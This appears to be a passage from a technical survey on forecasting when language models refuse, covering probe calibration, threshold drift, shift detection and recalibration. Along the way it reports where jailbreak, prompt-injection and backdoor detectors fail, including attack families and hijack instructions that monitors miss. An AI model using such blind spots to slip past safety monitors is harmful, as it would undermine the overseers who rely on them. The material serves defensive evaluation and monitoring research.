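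*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) splits its held-out prompts in half, fits Platt scaling and isotonic regression on one half, and compares the expected calibration error of the raw and corrected scores on the other. Its probes predict whether a model answers medical questions correctly, but the experiment would be easy to repeat with refusal labels.

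### Asking the model instead

Direct measurements exist for forecasts that models make in words. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) assembled 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, from plainly safe to plainly harmful, and added two paraphrases of each. The 50 most harmful requests came from AdvBench. Four models predicted whether they would refuse each version and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model then received the same request in a new conversation, and a classifier labeled its reply as a full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Partial refusals counted as refusals.

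Gondil grouped the requests by how often the model refused their different versions:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, refused 0–20% of the time | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| Accuracy, refused 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Accuracy, refused 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy, refused 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
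| Accuracy, all requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| ECE | 0.048 | 0.017 | 0.095 | 0.216 |

Llama's predictions distinguished refusals from answers about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, according to a signal-detection measure that excludes bias. But Llama predicted refusal far too often, including for almost a third of the requests it nearly always answered. Its most confident predictions were right only 76.3% of the time, compared with 80% overall, so its confidence didn't help identify these errors. A developer could correct much of the bias by grouping the predictions into ten bins, yes or no at each of five confidence levels, and using the observed refusal rate in each bin as the forecast.

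These ECE values describe confidence that the prediction is right, so they are not directly comparable with the ECE of a refusal probability. Gondil doesn't say how the five-point scale maps to probabilities, but the figures are consistent with treating 5 as 100%. In that case, the ECE would mostly measure how often a model is wrong when it is most confident. Llama chose 5 for 79.1% of its predictions and was wrong on 23.7% of those, which would contribute 0.791 × 0.237 = 0.19 to its ECE of 0.216. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 98.3% of the time when it chose 5, and its errors there would contribute about 0.015 to its ECE of 0.017.

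Accuracy fell in all four models near the boundary between refusing and answering, but much of that drop was unavoidable. Most requests had three versions with one reply each, so a refusal rate between 20% and 40% means the model refused one version of three. The same prediction for all three versions could then be right at most 67% of the time. Three replies also can't produce a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, so the near absence of such rates doesn't support Gondil's conclusion that models are rarely undecided. Many replies to each exact wording would show whether the models are undecided or sensitive to phrasing.

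The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. When only full refusals counted, Llama's accuracy barely changed, but GPT-5.2's fell from 88.9% to 56.8% because it often declines part of a request and helps with the rest.

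## How ranking, threshold and probabilities hold up when the prompts change

A developer fits and tests a refusal forecaster on one set of prompts, but users then send different ones. The ranking, the threshold or the probabilities may be less reliable on the new prompts, and often one of these fails while the others still work.

### Three kinds of failure

In the bell-curve example, answered prompts have an average score of 0 and refused prompts an average of 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold for a 5% FPR is 1.645. The table shows how four changes affect the forecasts if nobody adjusts anything. The model refuses half of the prompts in every row except the last.

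| What changes | AUROC | FPR | TPR | Precision | True chance of refusal at a score of 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.961 | 5.0% | 80% | 94% | 73% |
| Both groups move up by 0.5 | 0.961 | 12.6% | 91% | 88% | 43% |
| Only answered prompts move up by 0.5 | 0.921 | 12.6% | 80% | 86% | 57% |
| Only refused prompts move down by 0.5 | 0.921 | 5.0% | 64% | 93% | 78% |
| The model refuses 2% of prompts, not 50% | 0.961 | 5.0% | 80% | 25% | 5% |

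When the scores of refused and answered prompts all rise by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same. But the threshold now flags 12.6% of answered prompts, and a score that used to correspond to a 73% chance of refusal now corresponds to 43%. This happens when something adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation, as a new system prompt might approximately do, which changes every score by $\hat r\cdot\delta$, the component of $\delta$ along the refusal direction. Reporting only the AUROC on the new prompts would hide this shift.

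Suppose instead that only the answered prompts' scores rise, perhaps because users ask more borderline questions than the collection contained. The FPR is again 12.6%, but the ranking is also worse, so a developer can't distinguish this case from the previous one by the FPR alone. If only the refused prompts' scores fall, the forecaster misses 36% of refusals instead of 20%, but the FPR doesn't change, so a developer who tracked only false alarms would see no problem.

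A change in the base rate doesn't by itself affect the AUROC, FPR or TPR, but it changes precision and makes the probabilities wrong. Base rates can differ greatly even between similar sets of prompts. Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, measured how often Llama 3 8B Instruct refused prompts from several benchmarks, with a larger model as the judge. It refused 8.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 60.6% of those in the hard part of OR-Bench, although both sets consist of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. If refused prompts had the same score distribution in both sets, and answered prompts did too, a score that meant a 50% chance of refusal on XSTest would mean 94% on OR-Bench. A second Llama 3 8B model, fine-tuned to name a category of refusal before declining, refused more of the XSTest prompts (28.0%) than the OR-Bench ones (23.9%),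 so a developer can't assume that a difference measured on one model will hold for another.

### Curated prompts and real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether thresholds set on curated prompts still work on prompts from real users. They ran five detectors on each of four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. The labels again mark attack prompts, not refusals.

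The simplest detector is a linear probe, a logistic regression on activations fitted to 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. HiddenDetect uses refusal-related features of the activations, which makes it the closest of the five to a refusal projection. MTK, which appeared earlier, compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts. GradSafe makes a similar comparison with gradients, which determine how training on a prompt would change the model's parameters. The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, is a baseline that flags text containing improbable stretches and doesn't use internal representations.

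For each detector, Tehabsim and colleagues set a 5% threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. They then applied it to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, both of which contain real users' messages to chatbots. These are some of the realised FPRs:

| Detector | Benign prompts | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | ToxicChat | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
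| Linear probe | WildChat | 23.2% | 17.4% | 25.6% | 15.2% |
| HiddenDetect | ToxicChat | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| HiddenDetect | WildChat | 10.0% | 5.2% | 1.6% | 12.0% |
| GradSafe | ToxicChat | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| GradSafe | WildChat | 9.6% | 18.6% | 28.6% | 25.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | ToxicChat | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |
| Windowed perplexity | WildChat | 15.6% | 16.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |

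MTK's FPR on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% budget, all except HiddenDetect on Mistral. Some of the smaller excesses could be chance, since 200 prompts fix a threshold only roughly, but the linear probe's excesses can't be. If benign scores followed a bell curve of constant width, the linear probe's FPRs on ToxicChat would mean that those scores had shifted up by 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. The invented shift of 0.5 in the first table is at the low end of that range.

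HiddenDetect's threshold seems to have held up best, but the method hardly separated attacks from benign prompts on Llama-3 and Mistral, with average AUROCs of 0.59 and 0.63. On Llama-2 and Vicuna, it ranked prompts well, but its false positive rate on WildChat was at least twice the budget.

One reason for the excess is that 300 of the 800 benign prompts used to build the linear probe and MTK also came from Dolly. New Dolly prompts resembled those and got low scores, which pulled the threshold down. This can't be the whole explanation, since windowed perplexity has no reference prompts and went over budget on every model. Tehabsim and colleagues found that removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. They also ruled out the small number of Dolly prompts as the cause, because MTK thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false alarms.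 Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not exactly.

The Dolly problem could easily recur in a refusal forecaster if a developer fits the direction with everyday instructions as the answered prompts, then sets the threshold on more instructions from the same source. Splitting the source into disjoint sets prevents overfitting to particular prompts, but it doesn't make the source's prompts more like those the service receives.

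### What a correct false-positive rate costs

Tehabsim and colleagues next set the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested them on other ToxicChat prompts. This brought the FPRs back near the budget and exposed how much of the earlier detection had depended on excess false alarms. For the linear probe, the average share of attacks detected across the twelve families was:

| Threshold | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
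|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% budget, set on Dolly | 95.4% | 88.0% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| 5% budget, set on ToxicChat | 70.5% | 68.3% | 50.6% | 40.3% |
| 1% budget, set on ToxicChat | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |

The 41.6% on Llama-3 was the highest detection rate of any internal detector at a 1% FPR. MTK had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, on the same model, but detected only 17.4% of attacks at that FPR. The bell-curve example has nearly the same AUROC and a TPR of 57% at a 1% FPR, so assuming equal bell curves would have greatly overestimated MTK's detection rate.

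Averages over families hide two problems. In a ranking failure, attacks score no higher than benign prompts, so no threshold can separate them. On Llama-3, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.586 for a family named SAA. HiddenDetect's was 0.090, which means that SAA prompts nearly always scored below benign ones. In an operating-point failure, most attacks score higher than most benign prompts but still fall below the threshold. The linear probe's AUROC for SAA was 0.882 on Llama-2 and 0.885 on Vicuna, but with the threshold set for a 5% FPR, it detected 0.2% of SAA prompts on Llama-2 and none on Vicuna. The actual FPR was close to 5% on both models, so the low detection rates came from where the SAA scores fell and not from a drifting threshold.

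Operating-point failures, in which a detector ranks prompts well but misses most of them at its threshold, were common. Of the 16 pairs of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a detection rate below 20% at the 5% budget. Excluding SAA left nine such pairs, and the Zulu family accounted for eight of them. Some of these failures would disappear with a slightly lower threshold, as the MTK result on Llama-2 showed earlier, but others would not. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but detected only 0.2% of the prompts. Sampling error in the threshold can't explain that miss.

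### The prompts used to build the score

The choice of fitting or reference prompts can change results even if the test prompts stay the same. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only MTK's reference prompts, from the same sources, its detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. They also rebuilt the whole detector with 50 random seeds. The seeds set in MTK's public release had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth, so someone who rebuilds MTK would probably get somewhat worse results.

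Adding examples of the missed family to the reference prompts improved its detection on Llama-3 but not on Mistral. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA-like ones and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the same number of reference prompts with ordinary malicious ones changed almost nothing on Llama-3. On Mistral, it lowered detection of SAA nearly as much, to 35.7%, but lowered the average for the other families only to 41.7%.

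A mean-difference direction is probably less sensitive than MTK's score because it averages over all its fitting prompts, whereas MTK's score depends on the order of the few nearest reference prompts. But the study didn't repeat the experiment with such a direction, so a developer who adds a new kind of refusal to the fitting set should still check that forecasts for the old kinds remain accurate.

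The main obstacle to applying these results to refusal forecasts is that the labels separate benign prompts from attacks, rather than refused prompts from answered ones. A model may refuse some of the benign prompts and answer some of the attacks, so the real FPR for refusals could be lower or higher than the figures in the table. However, the shift in benign scores between collections doesn't depend on the labels, and this shift makes a transferred threshold unreliable.

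Another limit is that Tehabsim and colleagues assumed attackers don't adapt to the detector. They also caution that two collections of users' prompts can't represent every service. They tested their own adaptations of HiddenDetect and, on every model but Llama-2, of GradSafe, rather than the published versions. The four models are small and date from 2023 and 2024.

### New collections of harmful prompts

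The ranking often survives a change of prompts better than the threshold does. Llorente-Saguer fitted harm directions on AdvBench and Alpaca and then, without refitting, applied them to three collections that had played no part in the fitting. HarmBench and JailbreakBench supplied harmful requests, and XSTest supplied harmless ones. With the direction optimised for AUROC, the averages over 12 small models were:

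| Harmful prompts | AUROC for harm against Alpaca | AUROC for harm against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (used for fitting) | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The worst result for a single model on a new collection was 0.941. The plain difference of means held up less well, falling to 0.913 in one model.

These are good rankings, but the drop in AUROC matters more than its size suggests. If scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal variance, going from an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.961 would cut the TPR at 1% FPR from 86% to 57%. Surprisingly, XSTest was the easier set of negatives in every row, though it should be the harder one. Most XSTest prompts are questions, while AdvBench and Alpaca consist mainly of commands. The direction may have given questions low scores, in which case part of the ranking reflects the form of the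 request.

Llorente-Saguer didn't fix a threshold in advance, so the test doesn't show how well one would have held up. A threshold set on Alpaca and then used on XSTest might have given far more false alarms than planned, or far fewer. Changes in format can matter too, such as long inputs and conversations with several turns, which Google DeepMind examines in its work on Gemini probes.

### A changed model

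A new version of the model changes the activations even if the prompts stay the same. To see how much, Llorente-Saguer took the mean-difference direction from each base model, the version before chat training, and applied it to the chat version:

| Model family | Angle between the two directions | AUROC for harm, chat model's own direction | AUROC for harm, base model's direction | TPR at 1% FPR, own direction | TPR at 1% FPR, base model's direction |
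|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.643 | 0.597 |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.821 | 0.815 |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.827 | 0.754 |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.751 | 0.175 |

In three families the old direction still worked well. In Gemma-3 the AUROC fell by 0.057 to 0.922, and the TPR at 1% FPR fell from 0.751 to 0.175. A developer who checked only the AUROC might not have been alarmed. Both TPRs are measured at the same FPR, so a new threshold can't recover the loss. The chat model separates harmful from harmless prompts as cleanly as the others do, but along a different direction, so the developer has to fit the direction again. Llorente-Saguer doesn't know why Gemma-3 behaves differently, so nobody can predict which model updates will have this effect.

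Directions transferred more easily between chat models and copies with refusal removed, with the AUROC for harm dropping by at most 0.003. This stability is excellent for detecting harm, but it would make the score unreliable for forecasting refusal, because harmful prompts would still rank highest after the model had stopped refusing most of them. Nearly every forecast of refusal would then be wrong, and testing against harm labels would not reveal the problem.

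Refusal directions may also change more during training than harm directions. Alagharu and colleagues computed directions for five kinds of refusal in their fine-tuned Llama model and in its base model. The cosine similarity between the two models' directions for each kind ranged from −0.006 to 0.123, so they were almost perpendicular. However, the researchers appended a refusal-category token to each prompt and read the activation there. That token had no special meaning for the base model, which may account for much of the difference.

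### Refusals of another kind

Users may also start sending more prompts that the model declines for reasons other than danger. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers eleven categories of refusal, including requests that involve crimes, are too incomplete to answer, or ask for something the model can't do, such as processing audio. It computes a direction for each category from at least 32 prompts that call for a refusal and an equal number of benign ones, then compares the directions by cosine similarity.

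A similarity can be translated into a rough forecast of performance. Let $\hat r_A$ be the unit-length direction for safety refusals, and let $r_B$ be the vector from the average answered prompt to the average prompt refused for reason B. On the safety direction, the average scores of those two groups differ by

$$\hat r_A\cdot r_B=\lVert r_B\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the directions. Suppose that each kind of refusal would be 2.5 standard deviations from the answered prompts on its own direction, as in the bell-curve example, and that scores on the safety direction always have a standard deviation of 1. The published similarities would then imply:

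| Kind of refusal | Similarity to the safety direction | Gap on the safety direction | AUROC | TPR at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safety refusals used to fit the direction | 1 | 2.50 | 0.96 | 80% |
| Help with crimes | 0.734 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 58% |
| Safety refusals from another collection | 0.663 | 1.66 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Requests the model can't carry out | 0.297 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 18% |
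| Incomplete requests | 0.127 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 9% |

Only the similarities in this table are measured. Real groups will differ in their gaps and spreads, so the last two columns only illustrate how badly the forecast could do. If those columns were accurate, changing the mix of refusals from 90% safety refusals and 10% incomplete requests to equal shares would be enough to lower the TPR from 73% to 45%, while the FPR would stay at 5%.

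In the third row, both directions come from safety refusals, but from different collections, and their similarity is only 0.663. The second collection's safety direction is closer to that collection's direction for unanswerable questions, at 0.719. Some of the apparent difference between kinds of refusal is therefore a difference between collections, in the style of the prompts or in the benign prompts chosen for contrast.

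The directions look more alike in experiments that use them to control refusal. Adding any of the eleven at high strength made a Gemma model refuse at least 98% of harmful test prompts and 88% of benign ones, although the wording of the refusals varied. But adding a direction at high strength can cause refusals even on prompts that normally barely register on it. Removing directions shows their differences more clearly. The Gemma model normally refused half of the harmful test prompts, which the experimenters had selected to give that rate. Removing the crime direction cut this to zero, while removing the direction for incomplete requests cut it only to 34%, so the two are not interchangeable. Neither the addition nor the removal experiment measured a forecast.

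Alagharu and colleagues fitted one probe to five kinds of refusal. On validation prompts, it had a true positive rate of 96.9% and a false positive rate of 2.1%. This was about as easy as the task gets, because they had chosen a model fine-tuned to name the same categories, and the labels came from the dataset instead of the model's replies. The probe's scores still differed between categories. The five highest-scoring prompts in their ranking were all requests with safety concerns, scoring from 18.6 to 20.3, while the five lowest were incomplete or unsupported requests, scoring from −4.7 to −7.9. A threshold or probability curve fitted mostly to safety refusals could therefore be badly wrong for a service where most refusals are of the other kinds.

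### Tests that used the model's own refusals

Two studies from the first section changed the prompts and checked the forecasts against what the model did. The direction that Goel and colleagues fitted on general instructions ranked refusals of posts about suicide and self-harm with an AUROC of only 0.73 in the worst case, a serious ranking failure by the standards of the harm results above. AUROC doesn't show how well a threshold set on the general instructions would have worked on the posts.

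In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, the threshold was unreliable. It was meant to give a 1% FPR but flagged 27% of the answered requests in one test group, along with 94% of the refused ones. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, these two rates would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.94, so the ranking was probably still good. The answered prompts would also have scored 1.7 standard deviations higher than the benign ones, at least twice the shift implied by the linear probe's false alarms on ToxicChat.

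Neither study tested probabilities, nor did the work with harm and attack labels. A fair test would fit the probability curve on one collection, apply it unchanged to another, and compare the forecasts with refusal rates from several sampled replies per prompt. The gap between Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rates of 8.4% and 60.6% on harmless prompts suggests that errors in the probabilities could be large even where the ranking holds.

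## Noticing a change of prompts and recalibrating

To keep a refusal forecaster accurate after its release, the developer logs its scores, compares recent scores with those from the data used to set the threshold, labels a sample of recent prompts and works out what has changed. Depending on the change, the developer then resets the threshold, refits the probability curve or refits the direction. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from three studies of text classifiers for harmful prompts, detectors of prompt injection and probes for high-stakes conversations. None of them tests a refusal projection.

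### Logging the scores

For each prompt, the log should record the projection score, the date, the versions of the model and the system prompt, the reply, and any action the service took because of the forecast. It should also include the activation, at least for a sample of prompts, because the developer needs activations to refit the direction and can't recover them from the scores. An activation of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes 8 kilobytes, so 100,000 activations take less than a gigabyte.

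The developer should also run the threshold-setting prompts through the current version of the service from time to time. If the same prompts get different scores, the cause is a change in the model, the system prompt or the software. If their scores have not changed but scores on live prompts have, users are sending different prompts.

### Comparing recent scores with old ones

The simplest number to watch is the share of prompts that the threshold flags. In the bell-curve example, with a refusal rate of 2%, a threshold of 1.645 flags 6.5% of prompts. If the scores of refused and answered prompts both rise by 0.5, the share rises to 14%. It would also rise to 14% if the model began to refuse 12% of prompts and the scores within each group stayed the same. In that case the threshold would still give a 5% FPR and would not need to change, so a rise in the flagged share is only a reason to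 check labels.

A comparison of whole distributions also picks up changes far from the threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

$$D=\max_x\,\lvert F_{\text{recent}}(x)-F_{\text{old}}(x)\rvert,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$. When answered prompts move up by 0.5 in the example, the gap is largest at a score of 0.25. About 60% of the old scores lie below that point but only 40% of the new ones, so $D$ is 0.20. Two samples of 100 scores from the same source exceed 0.19 about one time in 20, so 100 recent prompts are hardly enough to reveal this shift. With 1,000 scores in each sample, the corresponding limit is 0.06.

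Those limits apply to a single comparison. If a monitor repeats the comparison after every new prompt, the KS value is more likely to exceed them at some point by chance. To account for this, Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran 50 streams of unchanged prompts, recorded the highest KS value in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those values.

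Leong tested the alarm on four text classifiers that score prompts for harm. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from another collection, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. The alarm went off at some point in all 800 test streams. In 694 (86.8%), it went off after the change and did not go off in a matching stream without a change. With windows of 100, the average delay was 40 prompts. The averages for individual pairs of classifier and collection ranged from 24 to 94 prompts.

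Real changes will probably be harder to notice. The prompts in these streams switched abruptly from harmless to mostly harmful, which is close to a sudden jump in the base rate. Leong didn't measure whether the classifiers had become less accurate. In a simulation where a constant share of the prompts had changed, the KS alarm reached 80% detection only when that share was at least 20%. A cumulative-sum alarm, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% share after about 930 prompts. However, two runs of that alarm on varied harmless traffic gave false-alarm rates of 100% and 6.6%, and Leong did not reconcile them.

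The old scores have to come from traffic like the service's own. When Leong gave one classifier a mixture of harmless chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the KS alarm's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm level on a sample of that mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

### Labels from the model's own replies

Leong points out that labels for safety classifiers rarely arrive in real time, since somebody has to decide whether each prompt was harmful. Refusal is easier to label because the logged reply shows the outcome, so the developer can keep collecting labels for as long as the service runs. This only requires passing the replies to the judge from the labelling stage and checking the judge again by hand, since new prompts can bring refusals in unfamiliar wording.

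When refusals are rare, random sampling collects them slowly. At a refusal rate of 2%, 1,500 random replies contain about 30 refusals. Since the replies already exist, the developer can search them for likely refusals before labeling any. Suppose a loose phrase list matches 500 of 10,000 replies, including 180 of the 200 refusals. Judging all 500, plus 1,000 random replies from the other 9,500, takes the same 1,500 labels and finds about 182 refusals. Each of the 1,000 random replies then counts 9.5 times in every rate, because it represents 9.5 unmatched replies. The random replies are essential because only they can include deflections and other refusals that the phrase list misses.

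### When the forecast hides the outcome

Once the service acts on the forecast, it no longer gets a label for every prompt. If it cuts off every reply whose prompt scores above the threshold, nobody learns whether the model would have refused. Statisticians call this the selective-label problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can observe whether a defendant detained until trial would have missed the court date. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a closely related problem in medicine is called verification bias, because doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they select for a definitive test. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses the version closest to a refusal forecast, in which a threshold on the predictor's own score determines which outcomes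 the decision-maker sees.

Ashok and May's probe would have this problem in a live service because it replaces generation whenever it is confident enough. In their refusal experiment, the developer would have seen the model's own decision on only the 17% of prompts where the probe was least confident.

Ignoring the gap can be worse than never updating the threshold. Suppose the service in the bell-curve example blocks everything above 1.645, and the developer later resets the threshold to the 95th percentile of the answered prompts in the log. The log contains no answered prompts above 1.645, so the new threshold is 1.30 and the true FPR rises to 9.75%. The next reset repeats the mistake on a log that has been truncated further. After five resets the FPR is 26%, although neither the users nor the model has changed.

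Standard corrections for a biased sample give extra weight to the cases it under-represents. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that these methods often fail with selective labels, even if no unrecorded factor influenced the selection. With a strict threshold, they fail because there are no replies above it to give extra weight to.

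The developer can still estimate the false positive rate (FPR) if the service lets a random share of the flagged prompts through. In the example, with a refusal rate of 2%, the threshold flags 651 of 10,000 prompts. If the service lets 5% of those through, the model answers about 25 and refuses about 8. Each prompt let through represents 20 flagged prompts, so the developer estimates about 500 false alarms, close to the true 490. The FPR estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point. The service still avoids 95% of the replies it meant to avoid. The chance of letting a flagged prompt through can vary with its score, as long as the chance is never zero and the service logs it for each prompt.

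A lender or a judge who did this would put loans or public safety at risk. It does little harm in a service that cuts off replies only to save computation, because the model handles the extra prompts as it would have without the forecast. A service that adds instructions whenever it expects a refusal should also leave them out for a random share of those prompts, because otherwise it sees replies only to the altered versions.

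### Working out what has changed

With labels from recent traffic, the developer can measure the FPR, the AUROC and the refusal rate, and compare them with the original test results. The table shows this comparison for the four changes from the previous section. Before each change, the model refused half the prompts, the threshold for a 5% FPR was 1.645, the TPR was 80%, and the log-odds of refusal at score $s$ were $2.5s-3.125$.

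| What the labels show | What has changed | New threshold for 5% FPR | TPR at that threshold | Correct log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher FPR, same AUROC | Both groups moved up by 0.5 | 2.145 | 80% | $2.5s-4.375$ |
| Higher FPR, lower AUROC | Only answered prompts moved up by 0.5 | 2.145 | 64% | $2s-3$ |
| Same FPR, lower AUROC | Only refused prompts moved down by 0.5 | 1.645 | 64% | $2s-2$ |
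| Same FPR and AUROC, lower refusal rate | The model refuses 2% of prompts | 1.645 | 80% | $2.5s-7.017$ |

A change in the FPR is the easiest to confirm. If the scores of answered prompts have risen by 0.5, the old threshold flags about 25 of 200 recent ones, compared with 10 before. Confirming a change in the AUROC takes more labels. With 100 refused and 100 answered prompts, the AUROC's standard error is about 0.02, so a fall from 0.961 to 0.921 is only just distinguishable from sampling noise.

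It also helps to read some of the refusals that the forecaster missed. If most of them are responses to incomplete requests or questions about recent events, the model is producing a kind of refusal that the direction may never have covered.

### Resetting the threshold

To reset the threshold, the developer applies the original rule, such as the conformal quantile, to recent answered prompts. This is the easiest repair because it needs no refusals, and answered prompts are plentiful. If the judge hasn't yet labelled the replies, the developer can temporarily set the threshold on all recent prompts, provided refusals are rare. In the example with a 2% refusal rate, including the refused prompts would raise the threshold to 1.80, which gives an FPR of 3.6% instead of 5%.

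In both cases where answered prompts moved up by 0.5, a threshold of 2.145 restores the 5% FPR. When both groups moved together, the TPR also returns to 80%. When only the answered prompts moved, the TPR drops to 64% because the two groups overlap more, and changing the threshold can't reduce that overlap.

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for which resetting the threshold appears to be enough on most kinds of traffic. The detector looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off, by measuring how often a model accepts the words a smaller model proposes. On clean prompts, the average acceptance rate varied from about 0.68 for summarisation to 0.83 for maths problems, so a single threshold would not suit both. Within each of four sources, the AUROC was still between 0.874 and 1.000. *SpecGuard* recommends setting thresholds on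 recent traffic and updating them as the traffic changes.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) found a case where resetting the threshold made detection worse. The study tested three released detectors of prompt injection, the technique of hiding instructions in text that a model will process. Biswas set each threshold for a 1% FPR on a collection of standalone prompts, then applied it to emails and tables. Some of these documents contained a "hijack" instruction that changed the form of the model's output, for example by making it reply in emoji, without asking for anything harmful. Biswas also reset each threshold for a 1% FPR on the harmless documents themselves. The results for 150 hijack instructions and 778 harmless documents were:

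| Detector | AUROC | FPR, original threshold | Hijacks missed, original threshold | Hijacks missed, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.424 | 39.7% | 69.3% | 99.3% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86 million parameters | 0.625 | 14.5% | 69.3% | 96.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22 million parameters | 0.585 | 2.7% | 96.7% | 100% |

The original thresholds caught some hijacks only because they flagged too many documents of every kind. With AUROCs this close to 0.5, the detectors barely separated the two groups, as resetting the thresholds made clear. In a separate experiment, Biswas found that the scores depended on harmful wording or the surrounding text and did not rise when an instruction was embedded in a document.

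Biswas contrasts these detectors with a language model used as a judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which missed 80.5% of the hijacks at its original threshold despite an AUROC of 0.909. Biswas attributes the misses entirely to the threshold, but it probably explains only some of them. The judge's FPR on these documents was only 0.1%, so there was room to lower the threshold and catch more hijacks. But if its scores for hijacks and non-hijacks followed bell curves of equal width, a judge with that AUROC would still miss about two thirds of the hijacks at a 1% FPR. Biswas doesn't report how many the judge missed after its threshold was reset.

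Leong tested an adjustment that needs no new labels. It gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new traffic, then computes the conformal quantile from the weighted scores. The weights come from a logistic regression trained to distinguish old examples from new ones by their embeddings, the vectors a classifier uses to represent each text. For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old from new perfectly. Every old example then got the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had almost no effect, and the user received no warning of this.

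The test's target was 90% coverage, meaning that the method's set of plausible labels should contain the true label for 90% of examples. For Llama Guard, a text safety classifier from Meta, coverage on jailbreak prompts was 55.5% with the reweighting. Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before fitting the regression raised it to 88.5%. This was an odd test for the method, because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, and no weighting of harmless examples can reveal how harmful ones score. Activations also have thousands of dimensions, so a refusal forecaster would risk the same low coverage. A forecaster with fresh labels from the model's replies has little need for the method.

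### Refitting the probability curve

To refit the curve, the developer needs recent refused and answered prompts in their natural proportions, or weighted to restore those proportions. If both groups have moved by the same amount, the curve's slope stays the same and only its constant changes, from −3.125 to −4.375 in the example. A few dozen refusals can be enough for a rough estimate of the constant. If only one group has moved, the slope changes too, so the developer should refit the whole curve.

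If only the refusal rate has changed, the base-rate correction from the section on probabilities is enough, and it requires only the new rate. A threshold set by an FPR budget can stay the same, but a minimum-cost threshold must change because it depends on the refusal rate. For example, if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the minimum-cost threshold rises from 0.33 to 1.89 when the refusal rate falls from 50% to 2%.

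A new curve makes the probabilities match the observed frequencies again, but it can't restore lost ranking accuracy. In the example, 34% of prompts originally had a refusal probability between 10% and 90%. After the scores of only the answered prompts rise, a perfectly refitted curve puts 52% of prompts in that range. The forecasts are well calibrated, but more prompts are in doubt, so an audit would have to sample replies for more prompts.

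### Refitting the direction

When the AUROC has fallen, the developer has to change the score itself, using activations and labels for recent prompts of both kinds. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) provides the best evidence that this can work with few labels. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to recognise conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. They used about 8,000 training examples written by GPT-4o and tested the probes on six other collections, including medical transcripts and requests for harmful content.

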